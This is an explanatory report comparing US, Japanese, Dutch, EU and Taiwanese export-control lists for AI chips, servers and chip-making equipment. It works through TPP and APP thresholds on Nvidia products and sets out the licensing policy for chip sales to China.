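# Allied export controls on AI chips and chip-making tools: where the US, Japanese, Dutch and Taiwanese lists differ

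## How does an export-control list work, and why do four governments matter for AI chips?

An export control requires exporters to get a government license before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad, and a control list specifies which items are covered. The lists relevant to AI cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Since 2022, governments have argued most over the chips that train and run AI models, the servers built around those chips, and chip-making machines. The United States restricts sales of all three to China. Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, whose companies make much of this equipment, also restrict some of it, each under its own law and with its own list. The four lists overlap but differ, so a product that needs a license to leave one country may not need one to leave another.

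The current US restrictions date from October 7, 2022. That day, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces them, issued new rules to keep American exports from advancing China's military modernization and surveillance (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023).

### One server and the governments along its route

An American company such as Nvidia designs the chip for a data-center AI server. Sending that design to a factory overseas counts as an export of technology, so the US government has its first chance to require a license before the chip is made.

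ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Japanese and American companies supply other equipment on the chip production line. The Dutch and Japanese governments can refuse to license a machine for export, and so influence who can run a modern chip factory. That gives them leverage over China's attempts to make its own AI chips, but not over a server that leaves Taiwan years after the machine arrived there.

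Most of the physical work happens in Taiwan. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes over 90 percent of the world's advanced chips, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025), a survey of allied export-control law for the think tank CSIS. The island is also a center for assembling AI servers, according to *防老鼠屎 台灣供應鏈 盡職調查應更嚴格*, a Liberty Times report by 林 and 卓. A finished server can therefore ship from a Taiwanese port, where customs officers could stop it if Taiwanese law gave them grounds. The US also claims jurisdiction over the same server through the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), which applies US export law to certain goods made abroad with US technology.

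US and Taiwanese controls place obligations on different companies. Taiwanese chip and server makers mostly build to order, and when a US rule covers the product, the American customer who ordered it applies to BIS for the license. Taiwan's economics ministry described this arrangement in November 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *美國BIS對超級智慧晶片、伺服器遠端存取出口管制升級 經濟部說話了* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. 林 and 卓 add that contract assemblers cannot choose where the server goes. If the product were on Taiwan's own list, the exporter in Taiwan would have to answer to the Taiwanese government as well.

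Finally, if a buyer in Japan or the Netherlands resells the server to a third country, the buyer's country becomes the exporting state and its list applies. The Japanese and Dutch lists therefore matter for servers as well as chip-making tools, although those two governments have the most to withhold in tools.

Other countries are also part of the supply chain. The German company Carl Zeiss makes optics for ASML's machines. South Korea is the largest supplier of memory chips, but as of March 2025 it had added no chip controls beyond those agreed by international bodies. Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States cannot substantially slow China's progress while its allies keep selling the memory and chip-making equipment it withholds. In October 2022, an American official told Reuters that the new US controls would lose effectiveness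 over time if other countries did not join.

### From product to license

Exporters make the first assessment themselves. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, the opening guide to the US Export Administration Regulations, directs them to establish five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does, such as financing a weapons program.

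An exporter first classifies the product by comparing its technical specifications with the entries on the US list. The code of the matching entry is the product's Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. In 4A090, the entry for computers and assemblies containing such chips, the 4 stands for computers. EU and Taiwanese codes have the same form, so one can compare the lists entry by entry. A product that is subject to the regulations but fits no entry falls into a residual class, EAR99. BIS's *Commerce Control List Classification* notes that most American commercial exports need no license. An exporter in doubt can ask the agency for a ruling, but classifying a product wrongly does not remove a license requirement.

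The exporter next checks the destination. Most entries name one or more reasons for control, such as national security, and each reason corresponds to a column in a table of countries called the Country Chart. An X where that column meets the destination's row means that the exporter needs a license. BIS gives the example of an imaginary item worth $10,000 on its way to Chad, controlled for national security and anti-terrorism reasons. Chad has an X in the relevant national-security column but not in the anti-terrorism column, and one X is enough to require a license. The exporter can still ship without one if a license exception applies. One exception for this entry has a $5,000 limit, which the shipment exceeds, but another may apply, depending on its conditions. If none does, the exporter applies for a license, and officials decide whether to grant it.

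Taiwan's law calls controlled goods strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC). The Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023) require exporters to get a permit from the International Trade Administration before exporting them. The application normally includes the transaction papers and an assurance about end use from either the importing country's government or the foreign buyer. A standard permit lasts six months and can cover several shipments. A permit for destinations that belong to all four international export-control regimes can last two years.

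### Four kinds of control

Looking up a product on an export-control list shows only the controls on listed items. Allen and Goldston distinguish three other types of control, which can restrict a sale even when it is allowed under the list.

*Controls on listed items* depend on what the product is. Japan's 2023 rules, for example, require a license for 23 types of chip-making equipment, whoever the customer is.

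*Controls on named customers* depend on who is buying. In June 2025 Taiwan added the Chinese technology company Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its entity list, so Taiwanese companies now need a permit to export to either. Three months earlier, Allen and Goldston had found that no ally had publicly listed Chinese AI and chip companies in this way. Liu (2025), in *Taiwan puts companies behind China’s AI ambitions on export control list*, reported that experts thought the step largely symbolic, because US restrictions already bound Taiwanese suppliers. The listing did give Taiwan's own officials a rule to enforce. By June 2026 the list held more than 11,480 companies, organizations and people, and customs officers were to hold back any controlled shipment to them that lacked a permit, according to 張, in *邊境全面攔查！戰略性高科技貨品名單增列265項 無許可證一律不放行*.

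*Controls on uses* depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. A US rule published on November 16, 2026, covers data centers that rent computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A supplier that knows its advanced chips are going to such a data center needs a license if the center provides those customers with more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance, the US measure of an AI chip's computing power). According to *美國堵中國遠程租用 AI 算力漏洞 新加坡等 5 國晶片出口須申請許可* (2026), from the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk, the rule applies even if the data center is in a third country, and the operator cannot avoid it by splitting the center into smaller linked sites, because BIS adds their capacity together.

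*Controls on services* restrict what people do, even if no controlled product changes hands. Since October 2022, American citizens and companies have needed a license to support the production of advanced chips in China. The rule covers an American engineer who maintains a wholly foreign-made machine in an advanced Chinese chip factory. When Allen and Goldston compared the four systems in March 2025, neither the Netherlands nor Japan had an equivalent rule for its own engineers. The table gives their findings, plus Taiwan's 2025 listings and the American data-center rule. WMD stands for weapons of mass destruction.

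| Control on | United States | Japan | Netherlands | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed items | International lists plus US entries | International lists plus Japanese entries for chip-making tools | EU list plus Dutch entries for chip-making tools | List based on the EU's; a license also for 12 categories of chip-making equipment to China |
| Named customers | Entity List, including Huawei and SMIC | List limited to WMD and certain military concerns | None; EU sanctions serve instead | Entity list, including Huawei and SMIC since June 2025 |
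| Uses | WMD and military uses, advanced chip production, computing for Chinese companies | WMD and some military uses | WMD, some military uses, cyber-surveillance | WMD |
| Services | WMD; advanced chip production in China | WMD | WMD; military use in embargoed countries | None |

All four governments can put a chip or a machine on a control list. The three allies have far fewer other tools than the United States, so a lot depends on the exact wording of their lists. If an item is missing from the Dutch list, for instance, the Netherlands has no list of restricted customers to fall back on.

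### The common list, and what lies beyond it

The lists agree on most dual-use goods because they descend from the same text. The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement maintain a common list of arms and dual-use items. The arrangement was agreed in 1995 and succeeded COCOM, the Western bloc's Cold War export-control committee. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us*, members meet in plenary, normally once a year in December, and take every decision by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a new entry. They undertake to control everything on the list, but each government alone decides whether to approve a particular export. The arrangement also declares that it targets no state or group of states, so an entry written for China alone would break that principle.

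The common list has no legal force until governments write it into their own law. The European Union copies it into Annex I of its Dual-Use Regulation, along with the lists of three other regimes, which cover nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile goods. The Dutch Strategic Goods Decree refers to that annex. Japan lists the same items under its 1949 Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act.

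Taiwan belongs to none of the four regimes. It follows them voluntarily, and in January 2009 it adopted the EU's dual-use list as the basis of its own, according to BIS's *Taiwan Export Control Information*. Its economics ministry updates the list each year. The February 2026 revision made 127 changes, most to wording, and added 18 items, including some advanced chip-making equipment, as 聯合新聞網's *經濟部：先進半導體設備等18項高科技產品納出口管制* reported. Changes agreed at Wassenaar can therefore reach Taiwan's list through the EU list, but changes the US makes alone cannot reach it that way.

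Until 2022 this hardly mattered for chips. In January of that year the Semiconductor Industry Association (2022), the US chip industry's trade body, surveyed the allies' rules and found that their controls on chip-related items all fell within the Wassenaar list, apart from some South Korean and Taiwanese limits on technology transferred through outbound investment. In October the United States added four entries for high-performance chips and related equipment and software that Wassenaar members had never agreed to. Any ally that wanted to match them had to draft its own entries, under its own authority and on its own schedule.

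Japan and the Netherlands both used existing laws to restrict exports of chip-making equipment. Japan used its 1949 foreign trade act, and the Netherlands used Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security. Both governments announced their plans in March 2023, and the rules took effect in July in Japan and in September in the Netherlands. Chinese companies stockpiled equipment in the meantime. Their imports of chip-making equipment in June and July came to $5 billion, up from $2.9 billion in the same two months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis cited by Allen and Goldston. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. Allen and Goldston stress that both governments had the legal power to act sooner, so the delay must have another explanation, such as weak American diplomacy or allied reluctance.

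### Three kinds of gap

Separately written lists can diverge in three ways, and the remedy differs for each.

A *missing item* appears on one government's list but has no counterpart on another's. The clearest case is the AI server, which the United States lists under 4A090 but for which Taiwan had no equivalent entry as of November 2026. In an October interview published in The Straits Times (*Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China as part of*), Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said the government planned to add AI servers and cutting-edge chips to its list, which would make it a crime to send them to China without permission. He gave no date. In early November, *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reported that the ministry also planned to align Taiwan's rules with the US foreign direct product rule (FDPR).

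Two governments' lists have a *different threshold* when they cover the same type of product but draw the line at different levels of performance. Checking only whether both lists mention lithography, for example, would miss such a difference. Thresholds can also change. In September 2024, a year after its first national controls on chip-making tools took effect, the Dutch government extended its license requirement to less advanced models of deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, which are a generation older than ASML's extreme ultraviolet ones.

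*Different licensing or enforcement* can make two governments' controls differ even when their list entries are identical. In March 2025 American officials generally reviewed applications to sell controlled chips to China under a presumption of denial, which made the license requirement close to a ban. Reuters reported in 2023 that Japan did not plan to apply that presumption to its new tool controls. The Dutch minister responsible described a country-neutral policy of judging each application on its merits. These differences appear only in what officials approve and what customs officers stop, not in the lists themselves. The Semiconductor Industry Association found in 2022 that governments seldom coordinated individual license decisions and often did not report it when they did.

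## What exactly do the US entries for AI chips and servers cover?

The US entries for AI chips (3A090) and for computers and assemblies containing them (4A090) define what they cover by chip performance thresholds rather than by product name. Exporting a listed chip to China requires a license, which the US government can grant. In 2026 it licensed sales there of Nvidia's H200, which has more than three times the computing power at which the main control begins.

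The thresholds below come from BIS's *The Commerce Control List* as of August 12, 2026. BIS amended its chip rules again that November. The summary in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes new controls on data centers, destinations and chip factories, but no change to the performance thresholds or to the review policy for chips going to China.

### The two measures

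Most of the arithmetic in an AI model consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. Total processing performance (TPP) measures how fast a chip can do this:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can theoretically perform per second, in trillions. The formula includes a 2 because chipmakers count each step as two operations. Their data sheets already include this doubling, so an exporter can get the TPP by multiplying the advertised operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

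Chips usually work at several bit lengths, and exporters must use the one that gives the highest TPP. Many data sheets also advertise a "sparse" speed, which the chip reaches by skipping zeros, but exporters must use the lower "dense" speed.

The second measure relates this performance to the size of the chip:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable die area, in square millimeters, includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that chipmakers adopted at about the 16-nanometer generation.

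| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Density matters because buyers can link many small chips together. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 on a die of 250 square millimeters is far below 4,800, but its density of 8 puts it in paragraph a. Without the density test, a buyer could order three and get a combined TPP of 6,000 from less silicon than one large Nvidia chip uses. A designer can lower the density by spreading the same circuits over a bigger die, but each chip then costs more to make.

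Both paragraphs cover any processor that meets their performance thresholds, including graphics processors, Google-style tensor processors and custom chips. They exclude chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers, unless the TPP is 4,800 or more, so a powerful gaming card can fall under paragraph a. Such a card is eligible for the Notified Advanced Computing license exception, as are the mid-range data-center chips in paragraph b. An exporter can use this exception to ship to China without a license if it notifies BIS in advance and the agency does not object.

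### Memory, and chips the factory cannot identify

Paragraph 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and supply it with data. It applies to memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. A typical HBM3 stack delivers about 819 gigabytes per second from a package of roughly 120 square millimeters, a density of nearly 7. The paragraph covers memory sold separately, for example to a Chinese company that makes its own AI processors, but not memory already packaged with a processor if processing is the main function of the combined product.

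Contract chipmakers such as TSMC may not know how a customer's finished chip will perform. Under a note to paragraph a, BIS therefore presumes that an advanced logic chip from a contract chipmaker or a packaging company belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for a data center. The company can rebut the presumption with performance figures from a designer that BIS has approved or authorized. It can also show that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion), provided the chip was packaged at the chipmaker's own site outside China or at an approved packaging company. A customer's word about the chip's classification is not enough.

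In November 2026 BIS narrowed these options for designers it has neither approved nor authorized, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized, even though Israel is a friendly country, so those without approval faced immediate disruption. Designers based in Taiwan can qualify.

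### Three Nvidia chips put to the test

*H100.* Nvidia's data sheet for the main data-center version gives 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity. The dense speed is half that, 1,979 trillion. Multiplying by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 in paragraph a.1, so the H100 falls under 3A090.a and the exporter doesn't need to calculate its density. The density is 15,832 divided by a die area of 814 square millimeters, or about 19.4, which would also satisfy a.2. The Vanguard USA's report on the November 2026 rule, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), cites a TechCrunch calculation that roughly agrees with this TPP, in which 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s or H200s, or about 16,000 each.

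Nvidia designed the H20 for China. Its reported dense speed is 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368. That is too low for a.1 and 32 short of the 2,400 in b.1. The two remaining paragraphs, a.2 and b.2, start at a TPP of 1,600, so whether they cover the H20 depends on its performance density. On the same 814-square-millimeter die as the H100, its density is 2.9, below both the 3.2 in b.2 and the 5.92 in a.2. The H20 is therefore outside 3A090.a and 3A090.b. Its memory does not bring it under 3A090.c either, because the memory is packaged with the processor.

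The TPP of Nvidia's B300, a newer chip from the Blackwell generation, depends on the bit length used. At 8 bits, its dense speed is up to about 5,000 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 40,000. At 4 bits, its speed is up to about 15,000 trillion, for a TPP of 60,000. The rule uses the higher figure, which is over twelve times the a.1 threshold. The B300 has two dies, each close to 858 square millimeters, the largest size a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Even if both dies were that size, the chip's density would be about 35.

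### How a server inherits its classification

Entry 4A090 uses the performance limits in entry 3A090 instead of a formula of its own. Paragraph 4A090.a covers computers, electronic assemblies and components containing chips "any of which" meets the limits in 3A090.a, and paragraph 4A090.b does the same for 3A090.b. A server with a single H100 therefore falls under 4A090.a, regardless of its other components. The entry also covers a circuit board with the chip mounted on it, even if the board is shipped without its case or power supply.

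Exporters assess each chip in a server separately and do not add up the chips' TPP. A server with one H100 is covered by 4A090. Eight H20s have a higher combined TPP, 18,944, but a server containing them is not covered because none of them meets the limits alone.

Some servers also fit other entries on the list. A server that encrypts data may fall under 5A002, which covers encryption equipment. Another may fall under 4A003, which covers computers with high adjusted peak performance (APP), an older measure that counts only calculations of 64 bits or more. If those entries carried lighter conditions, an exporter could avoid the AI controls by classifying the same server under one of them.

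The ".z" paragraphs prevent this. Nine entries have one, and each covers items that fit the entry's ordinary description but also meet the AI thresholds:

| Type of product | Entries with a .z paragraph |
|---|---|
| Chips | 3A001 |
| Computers | 4A003, 4A004, 4A005 |
| Encryption and information-security equipment | 5A002, 5A004, 5A992 |
| Encryption and information-security software | 5D002, 5D992 |

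An H100 server that encrypts data, for instance, can carry the code 5A002.z and face the same regional-stability license requirement as a server under 4A090.a. Anyone searching shipping records or foreign control lists for AI servers therefore has to look beyond 4A090. The .z test does not use the memory threshold in 3A090.c.

### Why BIS rewrote the thresholds in 2023

The first version of 3A090, from October 2022, covered only chips that met two conditions. The first was a processing performance of 4,800 or more, calculated in much the same way as today. The second was an interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, of 600 gigabytes per second or more. This condition reflected how companies train large models, on thousands of connected chips that constantly exchange results.

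The control covered only chips that met both conditions, so a designer could avoid it by changing either one. Nvidia's A100 had a TPP of 4,992 and an interconnect that ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. For China, Nvidia introduced the A800, which had the same processing performance but an interconnect that ran at 400. It later sold a similar version of the H100, called the H800, which kept the full TPP of 15,832. Chinese buyers could thus legally import chips with over three times the threshold performance, losing only some speed in communication between chips.

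In October 2023 BIS replaced the old paragraph a with the present paragraphs a and b. This removed the interconnect condition, so the A800 and H800 were now covered on processing performance alone. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the change as closing gaps exposed by Nvidia chips designed to fall below the earlier thresholds. BIS also created the .z paragraphs to replace a broad reference to any other listed item that met the AI thresholds, under which exporters had to work out for themselves which entries were affected. Industry had complained about this kind of complexity, and one commenter told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed but said it was simplifying the calculations.

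Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. The chip has only about 15 percent of the H100's TPP, but its memory bandwidth is higher, at about 4,000 gigabytes per second against 3,350 for the main H100. Neither TPP nor performance density measures memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model. The rewritten rule therefore sharply cut the computing power Nvidia could sell for training models, but reduced the chip's usefulness for running them much less.

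### Where a listed item needs a license

In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended the license requirement for paragraph a chips and servers to the whole world. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the worldwide requirement stayed in the printed regulations until the November 2026 rule rescinded it.

The mismatch caused confusion about Chinese companies' sites abroad. On May 31, 2026, BIS explained in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that a requirement in force since November 2023 still applied. Exporters need a license to supply listed chips or servers to a company, wherever the goods are going, if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

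According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule restored the earlier license requirements, which depend on the destination. They cover China and other arms-embargoed countries, plus two groups of countries that the US regards as national-security or missile-technology concerns. The rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because buyers there might divert chips, with an exception for American-owned companies. Exports to the United Arab Emirates also need a license, according to Holland & Knight, unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved entities.

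Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan are not among these destinations. Exporters can normally ship an H100 server to a Japanese company in Tokyo without a US license. They need a license if, for example, the server is going to a Chinese company's Tokyo office or is for a data center that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

### How the H20 and H200 became legal to sell to China

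For years BIS reviewed applications to send listed chips to China under a presumption of denial. 3A090 did not cover the H20, so the chip did not need this review at first. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia to apply for a license anyway, which BIS can require by notifying a company directly, without changing the list. Four months later the government approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip, the MI308, in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service pointed to two possible legal obstacles: the Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, and a statute forbids BIS to charge fees for considering or issuing export licenses.

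The H200 was a bigger step, because it has the same TPP as the H100 and is clearly a 3A090.a chip. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow its sale in exchange for a 25 percent fee, as Free Malaysia Today's *US gives green light to Nvidia H200 chip exports to China* (2026) reported. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the change formal on January 15, 2026. It changed only how officials review license applications, not 3A090 itself. They now decide case by case on applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

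BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just below the new limit. The B300, with a TPP of up to 60,000 and a memory bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes per second, is far above both limits, and license applications to export it still face a presumption of denial.

To qualify for case-by-case review, the exporter must certify among other things that:

- American customers will not wait longer for chips as a result, and production for China will not take factory capacity from them;
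- the total TPP of the product sent to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received of the same product;
- the chips are not for military use, and the buyer will screen anyone who uses them remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from every shipment in the United States.

The policy also applies only to exports from the United States. Applications to send the same chips from any other country remain under a presumption of denial. The US would normally refuse a license for an H200 server assembled in Taiwan and shipped directly to Shanghai, but could grant one if the server went through the United States for testing. Routing the chips this way also lets the government take its share when they enter the country, which may avoid the constitutional problem with taxing exports. The terms of Nvidia's first H200 license, announced in February,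 included inspection in the United States and a 25 percent duty, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*.

According to Free Malaysia Today, the administration defends the sales by arguing that access to American chips discourages Huawei and other Chinese companies from redoubling their efforts to catch up. Opponents in both parties reply that the chips will strengthen China's military and erode the American lead in AI. The sales also affect whether Washington can credibly ask its allies for stricter controls. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

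Kessler told Congress on July 14, 2026, that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then BIS had licensed a wider group of buyers, as *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported. China was also deciding import permits case by case, and it approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that US licenses allowed up to 100,000 chips per company, but that most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

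## Would the same AI server need a license under the Japanese, European or Taiwanese list?

The answer depends on which chips are in the server. A server with eight Nvidia H100s exceeds the Wassenaar list's limit on 64-bit computing, which the EU, Japan and Taiwan have all adopted. A server with eight B300s is several times faster at AI work but falls far below this limit, because the B300 has few circuits for 64-bit arithmetic. The EU closed this gap in November 2025 by adding a control based on TPP, the measure used in the US entries. Japan's rules on electronics also use TPP. Taiwan had no TPP control as of November 2026, so its list can cover the H100 server only through the 64-bit limit and does not cover the B300 server.

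A server may also need a license for reasons unrelated to speed, such as its encryption functions, its buyer or its intended use.

### The Wassenaar entries for chips and computers

The European Commission's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) reproduces entry 3A001, which covers many specialized chips, each with its own threshold. Examples include fast converters between analog and digital signals and programmable chips with more than 700 digital inputs and outputs. The entry has no separate paragraph for graphics processors.

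The full text of paragraph 3A001.a.9 is "Neural network integrated circuits", with no threshold or definition. Read broadly, it would cover AI chips, but also the processor in an ordinary smartphone, which runs neural networks too. The EU evidently did not rely on that reading, because in 2025 it wrote a separate entry for chips with a high TPP and added a cross-reference to it under a.9.

Paragraph 3A001.a.10 could matter more to a contract chipmaker. It covers custom chips when the manufacturer does not know what the chip does, or does not know whether the equipment it will go into is controlled. The chip must also meet one of three technical tests, such as having more than 1,500 terminals. Large AI chips have several thousand. The paragraph stops applying once the manufacturer knows both facts, however fast the chip is. It also does not cover standard products such as the H100.

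The computer entries use similarly dated terms. Entry 4A004 covers "neural computers", which it defines as machines whose hardware can change the number and strength of connections between its parts in response to earlier data. An Nvidia server makes these changes in software. The entry also covers "systolic array computers", but only those that let the user control the flow of data at the level of individual logic gates. Google's AI chips contain systolic arrays, which are grids of arithmetic units that pass results to their neighbors, but Google's customers do not have that control.

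That leaves entry 4A003, which covers digital computers with an adjusted peak performance (APP) above 70.

### How to calculate adjusted peak performance

APP adds up the 64-bit speed of every processor in a computer, after multiplying each by a weight:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is a processor's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, of floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. Floating-point numbers are stored in a form of scientific notation. An exporter finds R by multiplying the number of operations per clock cycle by the clock frequency, which gives the 64-bit speed that chipmakers advertise.

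W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other kind. A vector processor applies one instruction to a row of numbers at once, and the definition requires at least eight registers that each hold 64 numbers. Nvidia's chips work on groups of 32, so the lower weight probably applies to them. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT).

Wassenaar members raised the limit from 29 to 70 WT at their December 2021 meeting. BIS added that meeting's decisions to the US list and also changed a license exception for computers rated by APP. Software and technology for developing computers have a lower limit, 24 WT.

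The measure suits the supercomputers that governments worried about when they designed it. Simulations of nuclear explosions or airflow around a missile run through long chains of calculations in which small rounding errors build up, so they need 64-bit precision. AI models tolerate much more rounding, so developers mostly train them with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers and often run them with 8-bit or 4-bit ones, none of which count toward APP. The rules set R at zero for a processor that cannot do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, so such chips add nothing to a machine's APP, however many it contains.

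### Three Nvidia servers

Nvidia lists the H100's 64-bit speed as 34 trillion operations per second on its ordinary circuits and 67 trillion on its tensor cores, which multiply blocks of numbers. The B200 reaches 37 trillion. Nvidia lists a total of 10 trillion for eight B300s, or about 1.25 trillion each. The table shows the APP of an eight-chip server for each model, at both possible weights.

| Eight-chip server | 64-bit speed (trillions per second) | APP at weight 0.3 | APP at weight 0.9 | Above 70 WT? |
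|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, ordinary circuits | 272 | 82 | 245 | Yes |
| H100, tensor cores | 536 | 161 | 482 | Yes |
| B200 | 296 | 89 | 266 | Yes |
| B300 | 10 | 3 | 9 | No |

The H100 and B200 servers exceed the limit even at the lower weight. So does a server with eight H200s, because the H200 has the same 64-bit speed as the H100. The B300 server is far below 70 WT even at the higher weight, and its two general-purpose processors would add only a few WT.

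APP therefore ranks the servers in nearly the opposite order from TPP. A B300 has almost four times the TPP of an H100, but the B300 server has less than 4 percent of the H100 server's APP. Nvidia used much of the newer chip's space for 4-bit arithmetic, which is useful for running AI models, and cut the 64-bit circuits that scientists use. An exporter who replaced a customer's H100 servers with B300 servers would supply far more computing power for AI, but entry 4A003 would not cover the new servers.

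The results also depend on how the chips are connected. Exporters must add together the performance of processors that run at the same time and share memory, which means one chip can read another's memory directly through the hardware. Nvidia's NVLink connections allow this among the eight chips in its main server designs. Processors that communicate only over a network or through ordinary input and output connections are not added together. A single H100 reaches 20 WT at the lower weight and 60 at the higher, so it does not exceed 70 alone. A server with eight H100 plug-in cards and no NVLink could therefore fall outside the entry.

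At the other extreme, Nvidia sells a rack in which NVLink joins 72 B300-generation chips. Nvidia lists the rack's 64-bit speed as 100 trillion operations per second, which gives an APP of 30 at the lower weight and 90 at the higher, not counting the rack's 36 general-purpose processors. Whether 4A003 covers the rack could therefore depend on the definition of a vector processor.

Shipping a server in pieces does not necessarily avoid the control. Paragraph 4A003.c covers electronic assemblies designed to be combined into a system above 70 WT, even if each assembly is below the limit when shipped. An H100 module built for an eight-chip NVLink server fits that description. The paragraph exempts product families whose largest configuration stays within the limit.

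### The EU's new entries, which bind the Netherlands

Annex I of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation applies directly in the Netherlands, where Dutch officials decide on the licenses. Until late 2025 it covered AI servers only if their APP was high enough. Regulation 2025/2003, published on November 14, 2025, replaced the annex and added two entries based on TPP:

- 3A501.a.16 covers chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more;
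- 4A507 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components containing at least one such chip.

The formula is the same as in the United States. A single listed chip makes the whole server subject to control, as under US entry 4A090. The H100 and the B300 are both far above 6,000, so an exporter needs a license for a server containing either.

The entry sets the limit at 6,000, and the drafters give two examples of chips meant to reach it. The first performs 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives 6,000. The second performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives only 4,800, the US threshold. BIS's rule contains the same 16-bit example, so the drafters seem to have adapted the American text and probably forgot to update that figure.

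The new entries have numbers in the 500s because they did not come from a consensus decision at Wassenaar. In EU codes, the first digit after the letter shows an entry's origin, with 0 for Wassenaar, 1 for the missile regime and 2 for the nuclear one. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) says the Commission had cited reports that Russia was blocking Wassenaar controls on emerging technologies, which kept those technologies off the EU list. The Commission proposed adding such items once the member states had confirmed corresponding international commitments, and the member states confirmed the first set in May 2025.

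A second set followed in April 2026. The Commission announced the resulting update on September 14, and the Council and the European Parliament then had two months to object, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*. *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from AEB, which sells export-compliance software, reported that the new list, Regulation 2026/2288, took effect on November 20.

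That update added chips with a TPP from 1,600 to just under 6,000 if their performance density is at least 5.92, the same density threshold as in US paragraph 3A090.a.2. According to National Law Review, this extension applies only to items designed for data centers. The update also covers computers containing the chips.

The next table applies the US and EU thresholds to six Nvidia products, using TPP and density figures calculated from published speeds and die sizes. The L40S and the older, slower A30 are data-center cards, and the two RTX products are gaming cards.

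| Product | TPP | Density | US paragraph | EU list from November 2025 | EU list from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | a | No | Yes |
| L40S | 5,864 | 9.6 | a | No | Yes |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | a | No | No |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 8.9 | a | Yes | Yes |
| A30 | 2,640 | 3.2 | b | No | No |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | None | No | No |

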